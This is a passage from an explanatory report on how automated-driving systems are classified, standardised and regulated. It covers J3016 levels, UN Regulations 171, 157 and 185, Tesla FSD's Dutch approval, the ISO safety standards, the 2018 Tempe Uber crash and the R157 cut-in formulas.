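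Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that puts legal texts online, and Right to Know, an Irish group, asked the European Commission for access to four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal. In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned both decisions. It held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that the public's interest in knowing the law outweighed the commercial interests. It did not rule on whether the standards could be copyrighted.

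The judgment probably doesn't extend to most standards for automated driving. The Court relied on the legal effects of harmonised standards, especially the presumption of conformity, which car standards don't have. If UN guidance names ISO 26262 only as a useful reference, a campaigner would have a weaker claim to a free copy, even if nearly every manufacturer follows the standard.

In 2002 an American federal appeals court held that a website owner could post a privately written building code that two Texas towns had enacted as law. In 2023 another held that Public.Resource.Org's non-commercial posting of standards incorporated by reference into law was fair use under copyright law. The judges noted that the three organisations that sued had shown no harm to their market after years of free posting. One of them, ASTM International, which writes standards for materials and testing, had increased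 its sales.

The standards bodies reply that sales help pay for their work. Volunteers write much of the text, but staff organise the committees, edit the drafts and keep old standards up to date. Without this income, the bodies might have to charge companies more to take part, which could give large firms even more influence. Some bodies let people read standards online for free but not print or download them, and several have supported an American bill that would protect their copyright in return for such access. ISO and its electrical counterpart, IEC, took the Commission to court in late 2024 over its release of standards that contain their text.

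The funding problem is real, but it doesn't justify charging people to read a text they must obey. Governments choose which standards to make binding, so they could also pay for public access to them. The case for free access is less clear when a standard is only one of several acceptable ways to comply.

The UN has been discussing how regulations should use private standards since at least 2011. That year the American delegate told WP.29 that standards cited in US legislation have to be freely available. This overstated the rule, because federal law requires only that they be "reasonably available" to the people affected. In a letter listed by GlobalAutoRegs, ASTM's president objected to UN Regulations that reproduce private standards and asked governments to cite them instead. Citation lets the standards body keep selling a document whose text would otherwise be free to anyone who opened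 the regulation. In 2013 another UN working party issued recommendations on referring to private standards, but the subject was still on WP.29's agenda in late 2025.

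## How classification decides which rules apply

An authority has to know whether a driving system is driver assistance or an ADS before it can apply any rules to it. Under J3016, that depends on the role the manufacturer has designed for the human. If the human has to watch the road, the human is the driver, and the manufacturer has to prove that the person and the system are safe together. If the human may look away, the manufacturer has to prove that the system drives safely alone. A company can therefore change which rules apply to a car by changing the human's role, even if the car drives the same way.

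### Roles rather than ability

SAE International states that manufacturers assign levels according to their design intent, and that no test can conclusively establish a feature's level. Measuring how late a car brakes or how often its driver has to correct it doesn't change its level. A car that covers 10,000 km without a correction is still at Level 2 if its maker designed it for a supervising driver. A shuttle that circles a campus at 15 mph is at Level 4 if its maker designed it to handle every problem there without a person. A Level 4 prototype stays at Level 4 while a test driver sits in it, because the finished product won't have one.

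The practical reason is that a system's ability varies with the street, the weather and the software version, but the person in the driver's seat needs one answer about whether to keep watching the road.

A drawback of basing rules on classification is that companies may choose the label with the lighter duties. California requires a permit to test autonomous vehicles on public roads. In December 2016 Uber put self-driving Volvos on the streets of San Francisco without a permit, arguing that they weren't autonomous because an employee had to monitor them. The state's motor vehicle department disagreed and revoked the registrations of sixteen cars. Tesla later told the same department that its city-driving software was a Level 2 feature, which kept its customers' cars outside the testing rules.

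### One car, two labels

Suppose a car has a feature that can drive it down a particular city street, stopping at the lights and giving way at the junction. The manufacturer first sells the feature as Level 2 and later as Level 4. The hardware, software and street are the same.

| | Labelled Level 2 | Labelled Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Person in the driver's seat | The driver, who has to watch the road | A passenger, who may sleep |
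| UN regulation | No. 171 | No. 185, once it is in force |
| The software misses a cyclist | The driver has to brake | Nobody else is there to brake |
| The car reaches the limits of its design | The system warns the driver and stops assisting | The system brings the car to a safe stop |
| Main thing to prove | The driver stays attentive and can correct the system | The system is free of unreasonable risk without a driver |

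The manufacturer can't reuse its Level 2 evidence as is for the Level 4 approval. If drivers corrected the car 200 times in a million kilometres, the good crash record is the result of both the drivers and the software. The manufacturer would have to work out what would have happened without those corrections. It may also find that the car needs new parts, such as a second braking system in case the first fails, because no driver can press the pedal.

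Traffic and liability laws, not the label, determine who pays a fine or compensates the cyclist. But those laws often use the same distinction, as China's draft traffic law does.

### The border in the UN rules

UN Regulation No. 171, in force since September 2024, covers driver control assistance systems. Its introduction cites J3016, classifies these systems as Level 2, and states that only an automated driving system may permit the driver to disengage from driving.

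R171 can set less demanding requirements for the software because a driver is always present. Some requirements are absolute, but for others, such as avoiding a collision, the system only has to "aim to" comply. UNECE also accepts that a system may be unable to follow every country's traffic rules when it changes lanes or turns, and reasons that the driver's involvement makes up for this.

R171 therefore has many requirements about the driver. The system has to check that the driver's hands are on the wheel, their eyes are on the road, or both. It has to warn a driver who stops paying attention and stop the car if the driver doesn't respond. UNECE concedes that this monitoring can't detect a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else. The approval depends on the driver's supervision, but UNECE also warns that the better the system is, the less closely drivers are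 likely to supervise it.

R157 and R185 cover automated driving. The name of R157, "automated lane keeping", sounds like driver assistance, which may explain why Inside Global Tech misclassified it. One car can have both driver assistance and automated driving. From 2024 BMW offered a 7 Series with a Level 3 system for motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h and a Level 2 system for higher speeds. Drivers using the Level 3 system had to start watching the road again when they went above 60 km/h.

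*The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that R185 divides automated features into its own two categories. An ADSF-1 feature needs a fallback user, and the system has to verify that this person is ready before handing over control. An ADSF-2 feature works without a fallback user. ADSF-1 roughly matches Level 3, and ADSF-2 roughly matches Levels 4 and 5.

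The category affects what the system has to do in ordinary situations. Suppose a police officer is directing traffic at a junction where the lights have failed. Under draft guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs, an ADSF-1 system could pass control to the fallback user. A robotaxi with an ADSF-2 feature can't rely on a fallback user, so its manufacturer might use a remote worker or let the officer drive the car.

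An ADSF-2 car may still have a steering wheel and a passenger who wants to drive. One of the October 2026 handover proposals from ETSC and four governments, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would have the car's system start a handover only if it can detect that the person is available to drive.

It is also getting harder for drivers to tell assistance from automation. In January 2026 GRVA approved draft amendments to R171 that extend hands-off driving and manoeuvres the system starts by itself, and sent them to WP.29 for a vote in June. Norway's delegate objected that this might bring driver assistance "too close to ADS", according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. Another proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), would let systems omit requests to hold the wheel on "highway-like" roads at up to 130 km/h. Drivers who no longer have to steer, hold the wheel or decide when to change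 lanes are still legally responsible for watching the road, and may find it hard to keep doing so.

### Tesla's system in Europe

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes, accelerates and changes lanes on most kinds of road while a human supervises. On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, gave it a type approval valid only in the Netherlands. RDW said a car with the system "is not self-driving" and that the driver remains responsible. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel, but they must watch the road and be able to take over immediately.

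Tesla's system didn't fully comply with R171, so RDW used Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, Regulation 2018/858. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, explains that this article allows new technology onto the market even if it conflicts with existing requirements, provided the applicant shows at least equivalent safety. Existing rules allowed hands-off assistance on motorways, but Tesla's system also allows it on other roads. The system can also adapt its speed to the surrounding traffic when the speed limit is uncertain. Some exemptions were necessary because the rules were written for separate functions, while Tesla's software works as a single system.

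Because Tesla's system was classified as Level 2, the case for approval could rely on the driver. Traficom calls the driver's monitoring and intervention the system's "primary means of risk management". A driverless version would have come under the European Commission's rules for fully automated vehicles, and Tesla would have had to show that it was safe with nobody supervising.

The Finnish agency Traficom wasn't sure that drivers could do this job in practice. A driver whose hands are off the wheel has to reach for it first, perhaps while it is turning, while still watching the traffic. The system reacts faster than a human in some situations, so the driver may have to anticipate its mistakes. Finland had not recognised the approval by late June, although Traficom took a positive view of the system overall.

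RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 3,000 hours of testing by RDW. RDW also checked Tesla's data from 1.8 million km of European driving and compared it with data from recent Teslas without the system. By mid-June, nearly 40,000 cars with the system had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents".

This is useful evidence about supervised driving, but it can't show much about fatal crashes. The Dutch average is very roughly five deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres, so ordinary traffic would usually cover 24 million km without a death. Outsiders also can't fully check the analysis, because RDW keeps commercially sensitive material confidential. RDW did, however, change Tesla's mandatory reports from yearly to monthly.

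Six days after the approval, the safety group ETSC asked RDW to publish its evidence, in *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026). It pointed to American research that had found no convincing sign that assisted driving prevents crashes beyond what automatic emergency braking and similar systems already prevent. It also asked how RDW had assessed the risk that drivers would come to rely on the system over weeks or months. That concern grew in September, when a US congressman responded to footage of 43 Tesla drivers asleep by asking NHTSA whether Tesla's driver monitoring works (Popa, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, 2026).

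The clearest conflict with R171 was that drivers could let the car exceed the detected speed limit by up to 50%. ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) called on governments to reject the function. The original text of R171 supports ETSC's claim of a breach, because it forbids letting the driver set a default margin above the limit. But Article 39 allows departures from such rules, so the breach alone doesn't rule out approval. Tesla still had to show that allowing the margin was as safe as allowing none, which is hard to do for speeding.

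In November, RDW approved cutting the speed margin from 50% to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). The margin now resets to zero each time the car starts (Jakobi, *Tesla Assisted Driving*), which makes it easier to argue that the margin is no longer a default. Drivers also have to hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h.

Tesla also changed the name to Tesla Assisted Driving. R171 advises against marketing terms that national authorities have found misleading. In *Publications*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith summarises a 2025 article documenting broad agreement, including from Tesla, that "self-driving" correctly refers only to systems whose users don't need to pay attention.

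Jakobi counts twelve EU countries that had recognised the Dutch approval by early December, most recently Italy. A committee of the member states may vote on EU-wide approval on 15 December. Approval needs votes from at least 15 of the 27 countries, with at least 65% of the EU's population. France and Germany together have about a third of that population, so without them nearly every other country would have to agree. Germany's transport minister backed approval in October (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*). France, earlier one of the main critics, announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour (Claims Journal, 2026, *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level*).

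Accounts differ on what would happen if the vote failed. RDW said in late 2025 that the exemption would remain valid in the Netherlands, while Claims Journal reports that a rejection would invalidate the national approvals. Under Article 39, if the Commission formally refuses authorisation, the authority must revoke the provisional approval six months later, which supports the second account. But a vote that falls short of a majority might not lead directly to a refusal.

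If the exemption were approved, the Commission would have to adapt the ordinary rules to the new technology, which Traficom expects to take about two years. Any manufacturer could then use the technology, so one company's exemption could change what counts as acceptable driver assistance across the EU.

### Criticism of the levels

Erik Stayton and Jack Stilgoe, who study the social side of technology, criticised the levels in *It's Time to Rethink Levels of Automation for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2020), partly because numbering them from 0 to 5 makes them look like a ladder of progress, with a car that can drive anywhere at the top. The ladder places a Level 2 system that works across a continent below a Level 4 shuttle that works on ten streets, although the two products have different uses.

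SAE International states that the level numbers in J3016 don't rank systems by merit or sophistication, or imply an order of deployment. J3016 is a taxonomy, and a level shouldn't be read as a safety score. That is a fair defence of the text, but ascending numbers make this misreading easy, and companies take advantage of it. Some carmakers advertise "Level 2+", a term that isn't in J3016 and suggests a car is nearly at Level 3. The driver of such a car has the same duty to watch the road as any other Level 2 driver.

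Stayton and Stilgoe also argue that the levels hide human work. A robotaxi at Level 4 may depend on remote assistants, mapping crews and people who retrieve stranded cars. In 2023 the head of Cruise, then a robotaxi company in San Francisco, said its cars were receiving remote assistance 2–4% of the time in complex city traffic. The cars would still be at Level 4 if that figure fell to zero or doubled, as long as the remote workers only advised them. SAE International can reply that the levels were meant to describe only who drives. A regulator that wants to know how many people a fleet needs to operate safely has to ask for that information separately.

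The criticism that companies can choose the label that suits them is harder to answer. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has called this the Level 2 loophole: a company can put unfinished automated driving software on public roads and avoid the rules for automated vehicles by making the customer responsible for supervising it. J3016's labels have legal consequences once a law refers to them, so calling it a mere taxonomy doesn't answer the criticism.

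R171 narrows the loophole in countries that apply it, since Level 2 systems there also need approval before sale. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 doesn't use the levels. Under the Act, a car counts as self-driving only if its maker intends one of its features to drive without human monitoring and the car can do so safely and legally. The maker's stated intention is therefore not enough to obtain the label, but a maker can still avoid it by saying that the car needs supervision, however well the car drives.

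## How engineering standards define a hazard

Once a manufacturer has settled what its system is and who supervises it, its engineers work out how it could hurt someone. The main engineering standards divide this work by cause. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a chip burning out and making a robotaxi's brakes fail. ISO 21448 covers cases where every part works but the software misreads the street. ISO/SAE 21434 covers deliberate attacks on the car's electronics. A company building an automated driving system usually needs all three, because one crash can have several causes.

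In these standards, a hazard is a potential source of harm caused by the vehicle's behavior, such as braking for no reason. The aim is the "absence of unreasonable risk", so some risk may remain.

### Hazards from malfunctions

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. A malfunction may come from a random hardware failure, such as a worn-out chip, or from a systematic fault, such as a programming error present in every car. The standard excludes "nominal performance", meaning how well a system does its job when it works as designed.

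ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) sets out the method for analysing hazards. Engineers pair each malfunction with a driving situation to get a "hazardous event". Kugler Maag, a consultancy, gives the example of headlights that go out on a winding country road in the dark. The same failure would hardly matter at noon. Engineers then rate each hazardous event on three scales.

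| Factor | What it measures | Lowest rating | Highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | How badly people could be hurt | S0: no injuries | S3: injuries that people may not survive |
| Exposure | How often the vehicle is in that situation | E0: practically never | E4: more than 10% of operating time |
| Controllability | Whether the people involved could avoid the harm | C0: generally controllable | C3: fewer than 90% of people could avoid it |

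The ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A, the least demanding, to D. ISO lists the level for each combination in a table, and adding the three ratings gives the same result. A total of 10 is D, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. If the total is lower, or any rating is zero, the company's ordinary quality management is enough.

Suppose the robotaxi's brakes stop responding as it approaches a busy pedestrian crossing. Someone could die, so the severity is S3. The robotaxi spends more than a tenth of its time near such crossings, so the exposure is E4. Few people on the crossing could get out of the way in time, so the controllability is C3. These numbers add up to 10, which gives ASIL D. Lowering any one rating by a step gives ASIL C. For example, a slow campus shuttle with the same fault might injure a pedestrian badly but probably not fatally, so the severity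 would be S2.

EE World's *What are ASILs and how do they work* lists steering as a typical ASIL D system and the radio as ASIL A. ASIL A is too high for the radio, because a radio that merely goes silent injures nobody and needs no ASIL.

The ASIL determines how unlikely the company has to make a brake failure, and how rigorously it has to design, review and test the parts involved. None of the three ratings used to assign the ASIL measures how likely the brakes are to fail. For ASIL D, the usual target for random hardware failures is less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours of operation. A fleet of 10,000 robotaxis, each running 20 hours a day, would reach that many hours in about 16 months.

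### Controllability when nobody is driving

Controllability depends on the driver, the passengers and anyone nearby. In an ordinary car, the driver usually matters most. If the power steering motor stops, the wheel becomes heavy, but nearly all drivers can still turn it. Engineers might rate this S3, E4 and C1, which gives ASIL B.

A robotaxi has no driver to turn the wheel, so the same failure becomes C3 and the class rises to ASIL D. People outside the car can still make some hazards controllable. For example, if the robotaxi slows gently for no reason on a straight street, the driver behind can brake.

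A second steering motor wouldn't lower the robotaxi's class, because engineers rate the hazard as if the system had no built-in protection. The second motor is a way to meet the requirements of ASIL D, because ISO 26262 lets a company split an ASIL D requirement between two sufficiently independent parts, each developed to the requirements of ASIL B.

In a supervised car, a low controllability rating such as C1 depends on the driver paying attention. The Finnish agency Traficom's doubts about hands-off driving therefore apply to this rating too, because a fault that engineers rated C1 may really be C3 if drivers have stopped watching the road. A fallback user in a Level 3 car may need several seconds to take over, so the manufacturer can't count on that person to correct a sudden fault either.

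### Hazards when nothing has failed

ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. It began as *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), a preliminary ISO specification mainly for emergency braking and driver assistance. In one of its examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes on a highway. The camera, computer and brakes all work, but the car behind may still hit the braking car.

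The full standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers Levels 1 to 5. It attributes these hazards to two kinds of "functional insufficiencies". An insufficiency of specification means the designers left something out, such as what to do when a police officer waves the car through a red light. A performance insufficiency means the design covers the situation but the sensors or software can't handle it, as when low sun blinds a camera. Either may go unnoticed for years, until the car encounters a "triggering condition", such as a junction that faces the sunset.

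The standard also covers foreseeable misuse. ISO gives the example of someone who turns on a motorway feature in a city, where it doesn't detect a red light. The standard doesn't cover deliberate tampering. The 2022 edition adds errors by remote workers, so a robotaxi company has to consider what happens if a remote assistant mistakes a rock in the road for an empty bag.

The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas. This table uses the numbering from *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025). The robotaxi examples are illustrative.

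| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: the car passes a cyclist on a dry street, as it has in many tests | Area 2: engineers know that low sun hides a certain traffic light from the camera |
| Unknown | Area 4: an odd scene that nobody has tested, but that the car would handle | Area 3: a scene that nobody has thought of, and that the car would handle badly |

Engineers shrink area 2 by fixing the problems they know about. They might add a second camera, or stop the robotaxi from using that junction at sunset. If tests then show that the risk is acceptable, the scenario moves to area 1.

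Engineers shrink area 3 by searching for hazards through road driving, long-term fleet tests and simulation. Each hazard they discover moves to area 2, so a growing list of known problems may mean that the search is working. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a tool that turns conditions such as blocked views and narrow passages into simulated layouts. If the navigation software breaks a safety limit in one of these layouts, the engineers have found an area 3 scenario and can replay it exactly while they work on a fix.

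Nobody can count the scenarios left in area 3, so engineers estimate their risk statistically. ISO's worked example is an emergency braking system that sometimes brakes unnecessarily. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) explain the calculation in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*. The system must not brake falsely more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. To find that limit, engineers divide the distance that all vehicles travel in a year by the number of rear-end collisions. With invented figures of 600 billion km and 300,000 collisions, the limit is one false braking event per 2 million km.

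If false brakings happen independently and at a constant rate, a test fleet has to drive about 6 million km without one to show that a system meets a limit of one per 2 million km. A system exactly at the limit would have only about a 5% chance (e⁻³) of driving three times that distance without a false braking. The limit is conservative in one respect, because many false brakings don't lead to a collision.

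This method is impractical for death rates. At the Dutch rate of about five deaths per billion kilometres, a fleet would need to drive about 600 million kilometres without a death, and might have to start again after a major software change. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways to reduce this distance. Several looked promising, but all had serious shortcomings, and none could fully replace road driving.

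### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 mph with an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

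| Seconds before impact | How the system classified her | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still, then travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately standing still and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then travelling along the next lane |
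| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's path; the system planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the system held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The system sounded an alert and began a gradual slowdown |

Uber's system detected the pedestrian in time and reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it never predicted that she was crossing the road. Uber also hadn't designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

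Uber had added the one-second delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake hard unnecessarily, which is the hazard in ISO's example. After the delay, the system could brake hard only if that would still prevent the collision. By then it was too late to prevent this one, so the system didn't brake hard even to reduce the force of the impact, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

The NTSB didn't use ISO's categories, but the crash fits ISO 21448 much better than ISO 26262 because the software was working as Uber had designed it, although an engineer could call the discarded records a systematic software fault. The braking delay and the failure to allow for jaywalking were insufficiencies of specification, and the repeated misclassification was a performance insufficiency. The triggering condition was a person pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk.

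It's harder to say whether the hazard was known. Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times. Its operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and Uber used motorised dummies to train them for this. Jaywalking was therefore a known hazard, in area 2. Uber may not have known how the software would respond to someone pushing a bicycle, which would put that scenario in area 3. A company can also know about a road hazard without its software designers acting on it.

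Uber relied on the operator to deal with whatever the software missed. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. An engineer might have rated the hazard as controllable, but only by assuming that the operator would pay attention, which Uber rarely checked.

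Uber had removed two other safeguards. About five months before the crash, it went from two operators per car to one. It had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, the braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movements and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

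Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history, allow for jaywalking and brake without the delay. It also limited tests to 25 mph. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. In ISO 21448's terms, the simulation was evidence that the scenario had moved to area 1, but it couldn't show how many other hazards remained in area 3.

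ISO 21448 couldn't have helped Uber, because the preliminary version came out ten months after the crash. Even the 2022 edition applies to series production vehicles, so it wouldn't have covered Uber's prototype either. Public protection from prototypes depends largely on testing permits, and Arizona didn't require Uber to apply for one.

### What ISO/TS 5083 adds

ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 apply to many vehicle functions, including ones that only assist a driver. ISO/TS 5083, published in April 2025, covers automated driving at Levels 3 and 4 as a whole, from design to operation on the road. It is a technical specification, which ISO can publish when a subject is still developing or experts don't yet agree enough for a full standard.

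Under ISO/TS 5083, a company first describes the automated feature and decides how much risk is acceptable. It then turns that decision into safety requirements, designs the system to meet them and collects the evidence in a safety case. It can draw on the other standards for particular kinds of hazard. One annex to ISO/TS 5083 covers the safety of artificial intelligence, and another includes an example of validating a system by calculating collision rates.

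The specification also includes safety measures outside the driving system. ISO lists training for users, instructions for emergency crews and the organisation of a robotaxi service. For example, a robotaxi's safety might depend on staff cleaning its sensors every night. The company would have to state this assumption and confirm that the cleaning happens, although testing the software would not reveal a missed cleaning.

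The standard doesn't settle how far a company has to drive before release. According to Betschinske and colleagues, a draft suggested that Level 3 systems need about as much road testing as the latest Level 2 systems. That much testing is affordable, but the manufacturer still needs other evidence that the system can operate without a supervising driver.

The specification has other gaps. It exempts systems that were already in operation or under development when it was published, including many of today's robotaxis. It also doesn't cover safety during development, so it wouldn't have applied to Uber's tests. By December 2025, eight months after publication, ISO had marked it for revision.

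### Deliberate attacks

ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats. In 2019, ISO assigned successful attacks to ISO/SAE 21434, then a draft, which ISO and SAE International published in 2021. Engineers using ISO/SAE 21434 list what an attacker might want to damage or steal, work out possible routes of attack, and rate the impact and feasibility of each attack.

An attack has no equivalent of exposure, because attackers choose when to act. A weakness that matters only at one busy junction might get a low exposure rating if it were an ordinary fault, but an attacker can wait until the car gets there. Engineers therefore rate an attack by how much time, skill, inside knowledge and equipment it would take. These ratings can go out of date quickly, for example when someone publishes a tool that makes a difficult attack easy.

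ISO/SAE 21434 also defines harm more broadly than ISO 26262, which is about injury. It adds financial loss, disruption and loss of privacy. Under this broader definition, stealing the travel records of every robotaxi passenger would count as harm even if the cars kept driving safely.

Some cases fall near the boundary between the standards. ISO 21448 covers the case where dirt on a stop sign makes the robotaxi's camera misread it. If someone puts a sticker on the sign to cause the same mistake, it is an attack, although the engineers may fix both problems by improving the camera software. A company with separate safety and security teams has to make sure that neither leaves such a case to the other. ISO/TS 5083 includes cybersecurity monitoring where an attack could affect the safety of the driving system.

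### Whether a good process means a safe car

Critics often object that these standards certify a company's process rather than how safely the car drives. An assessor can confirm that a company analysed its hazards, ran its tests and kept its records, but the car may still crash too often.

The objection has some basis in the texts. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* explains that some requirements of ISO 26262 are technical, while others concern the development process and show what an organisation is capable of. Under the 2019 version of ISO 21448, a company could claim compliance by listing the objectives and arguing that it had achieved them. The 2022 edition lets each company choose and justify its own criterion for acceptable risk, so two companies could both comply while accepting quite different numbers of crashes.

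Defenders can reply that the decision has to be made before the result is known. Nobody can drive 600 million km before every release, and waiting for enough deaths to measure the rate would allow the deaths that the standards are meant to prevent.

The Tempe case supports this reply. Between September 2016 and the crash, Uber's test cars were in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car, so the record showed little sign of a problem with pedestrians. Examining Uber's process would have revealed more. The NTSB found that Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety. Supervisors rarely looked at the videos of operators.

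Uber's written rules banned phones and required drug tests, but the company enforced the testing sporadically. An assessor who read only the policies would have missed this. Process requirements are useful only if the assessor also examines how the company works in practice.

The reply justifies process requirements, but not relying on them alone. ISO 21448 also requires companies to monitor vehicles after release, which can show whether the original estimate of the remaining risk was right. A regulator that wants different companies' cars to be comparably safe has to set the level of acceptable risk itself, because these standards leave that choice to each company.

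## The human driver as the measure of safety

ISO 21448 lets each company choose how much risk to accept. Vehicle regulators narrow that choice by comparing the system with a human driver. UN rules refer to a "competent and careful" driver and British law to a "careful and competent" one, but neither phrase specifies which crashes a system should have avoided. To work that out, regulators and companies use formulas, simulated drivers and death rates, which can lead to different judgments of the same car.

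### The cut-in formula in R157

R157, which covers Level 3 driving on motorways, forbids the system from causing any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) when a car in the next lane, travelling at 20 m/s, moves in front of it. The Level 3 car can easily slow down in time if the gap is 100 m, but no brakes could prevent a collision if the gap is 3 m.

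The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the boundary between these cases using the time to collision (TTC), which is the gap divided by the closing speed. The system must avoid the collision if

TTC > v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v is the closing speed. The TTC is the value at "lane intrusion", when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 m past the lane marking.

The formula comes from braking physics. The system needs 0.35 s to react, and in that time the gap shrinks by 0.35v. The car then brakes at 6 m/s², and the gap shrinks by another v²/(2 × 6) metres before the car stops closing on the other one. The gap must therefore exceed 0.35v + v²/12, and dividing by v gives the formula.

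In the example, the closing speed is 10 m/s. The braking term is 10/12, or 0.83 s, and adding 0.35 s gives about 1.18 s, or a gap of 11.8 m. The system must avoid a collision if the gap is 12 m, but is not required to if the gap is 11 m. This requirement applies only if the other car keeps a steady, lower speed and its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 s before the intrusion.

The formula allows 0.35 s for both perceiving the danger and building up the braking force, according to *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (Mattas, Albano and colleagues, 2022). No human could reliably do both in that time, so the formula describes what a machine can do.

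The European Commission's rules for fully automated vehicles are slightly stricter. They allow 0.1 s to start braking and 0.3 s to reach full force. Because the force builds up gradually, only half of the 0.3 s counts as lost time, so the total delay is 0.25 s and the threshold in the example falls to 1.08 s. For a shuttle with standing passengers, the rules assume braking of only 2.4 m/s², since harder braking could throw people to the floor. The threshold then rises to about 2.2 s, so the shuttle is not required to avoid some collisions that it would have to avoid if everyone were seated and belted.

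### Two simulated drivers

R157 measures the system against a human driver in situations that its formulas don't cover. In the original 2021 text, which Lexploria reproduces, the system must perform at least as well in these situations as "a competent and careful human driver could". An annex describes two simulated drivers that engineers can use to determine that level of performance.

Engineers put a simulated human driver into a scenario, such as a cut-in or a sudden stop by the car ahead. If the simulated driver avoids the collision, the scenario is classed as preventable, and the automated system must avoid it too. Otherwise, the scenario is classed as unpreventable. The United Nations still expects automated systems to avoid some of the collisions in this second group, so the simulated driver's performance is the minimum required.

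"Performance model 1" represents an attentive driver who reacts to emergencies. This driver notices a cut-in once the centre of the other car is more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane, because cars normally wander about that much. The driver takes 0.4 s to judge the risk and another 0.75 s to start braking. The braking builds up over 0.6 s to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². The driver brakes only if the time to collision is below 2 s.

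At a closing speed of 10 m/s, this driver needs about 2.1 s from the moment the other car starts to leave its lane, made up of 1.15 s to react, 0.3 s for braking to build up and 0.66 s of full braking. If the other car reaches the lane-intrusion point 0.8 s after it starts to leave its lane, the driver needs a TTC of 1.3 s at that point, slightly more than the formula's 1.18 s. If the other car drifts over more slowly, the driver has longer to react and can avoid some collisions that the formula does not require an automated system to avoid.

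"Performance model 2" is the fuzzy safety model, developed by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It represents a driver who anticipates trouble and slows down early. The model first checks whether the other car, at its present sideways speed, would reach the Level 3 car's path before the Level 3 car had passed it. If so, it calculates two distances, assuming the other car might brake at 7 m/s². The longer is the distance at which the Level 3 car can stay safe by braking comfortably at 4 m/s², and the shorter is the distance at which it would need to brake at its full 6 m/s².

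Between the two distances, the model increases its braking gradually from zero to 4 m/s². "Fuzzy" refers to this sliding scale. If a collision is imminent, a second calculation raises the braking to as much as 6 m/s².

In the example, a car following the fuzzy model starts to slow down when the gap is about 110 m, and at 90 m it brakes at about 2 m/s². Under performance model 1, it wouldn't brake until the gap was down to 20 m. The fuzzy model isn't always gradual, though, because its scale becomes an on/off switch when the two distances in the second calculation coincide. As *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out, this happens if the car will already be slower than the other one by the end of its reaction time.

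### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and IEEE 2846

Intel and its subsidiary Mobileye took a different approach in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules meant to ensure that an automated car never causes a crash. The car must keep a safe following distance and allow for hazards hidden from its sensors. It must not cut in recklessly or proceed merely because it has the right of way. It must also avoid a crash whenever it can do so without causing another.

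The minimum following distance under RSS is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B

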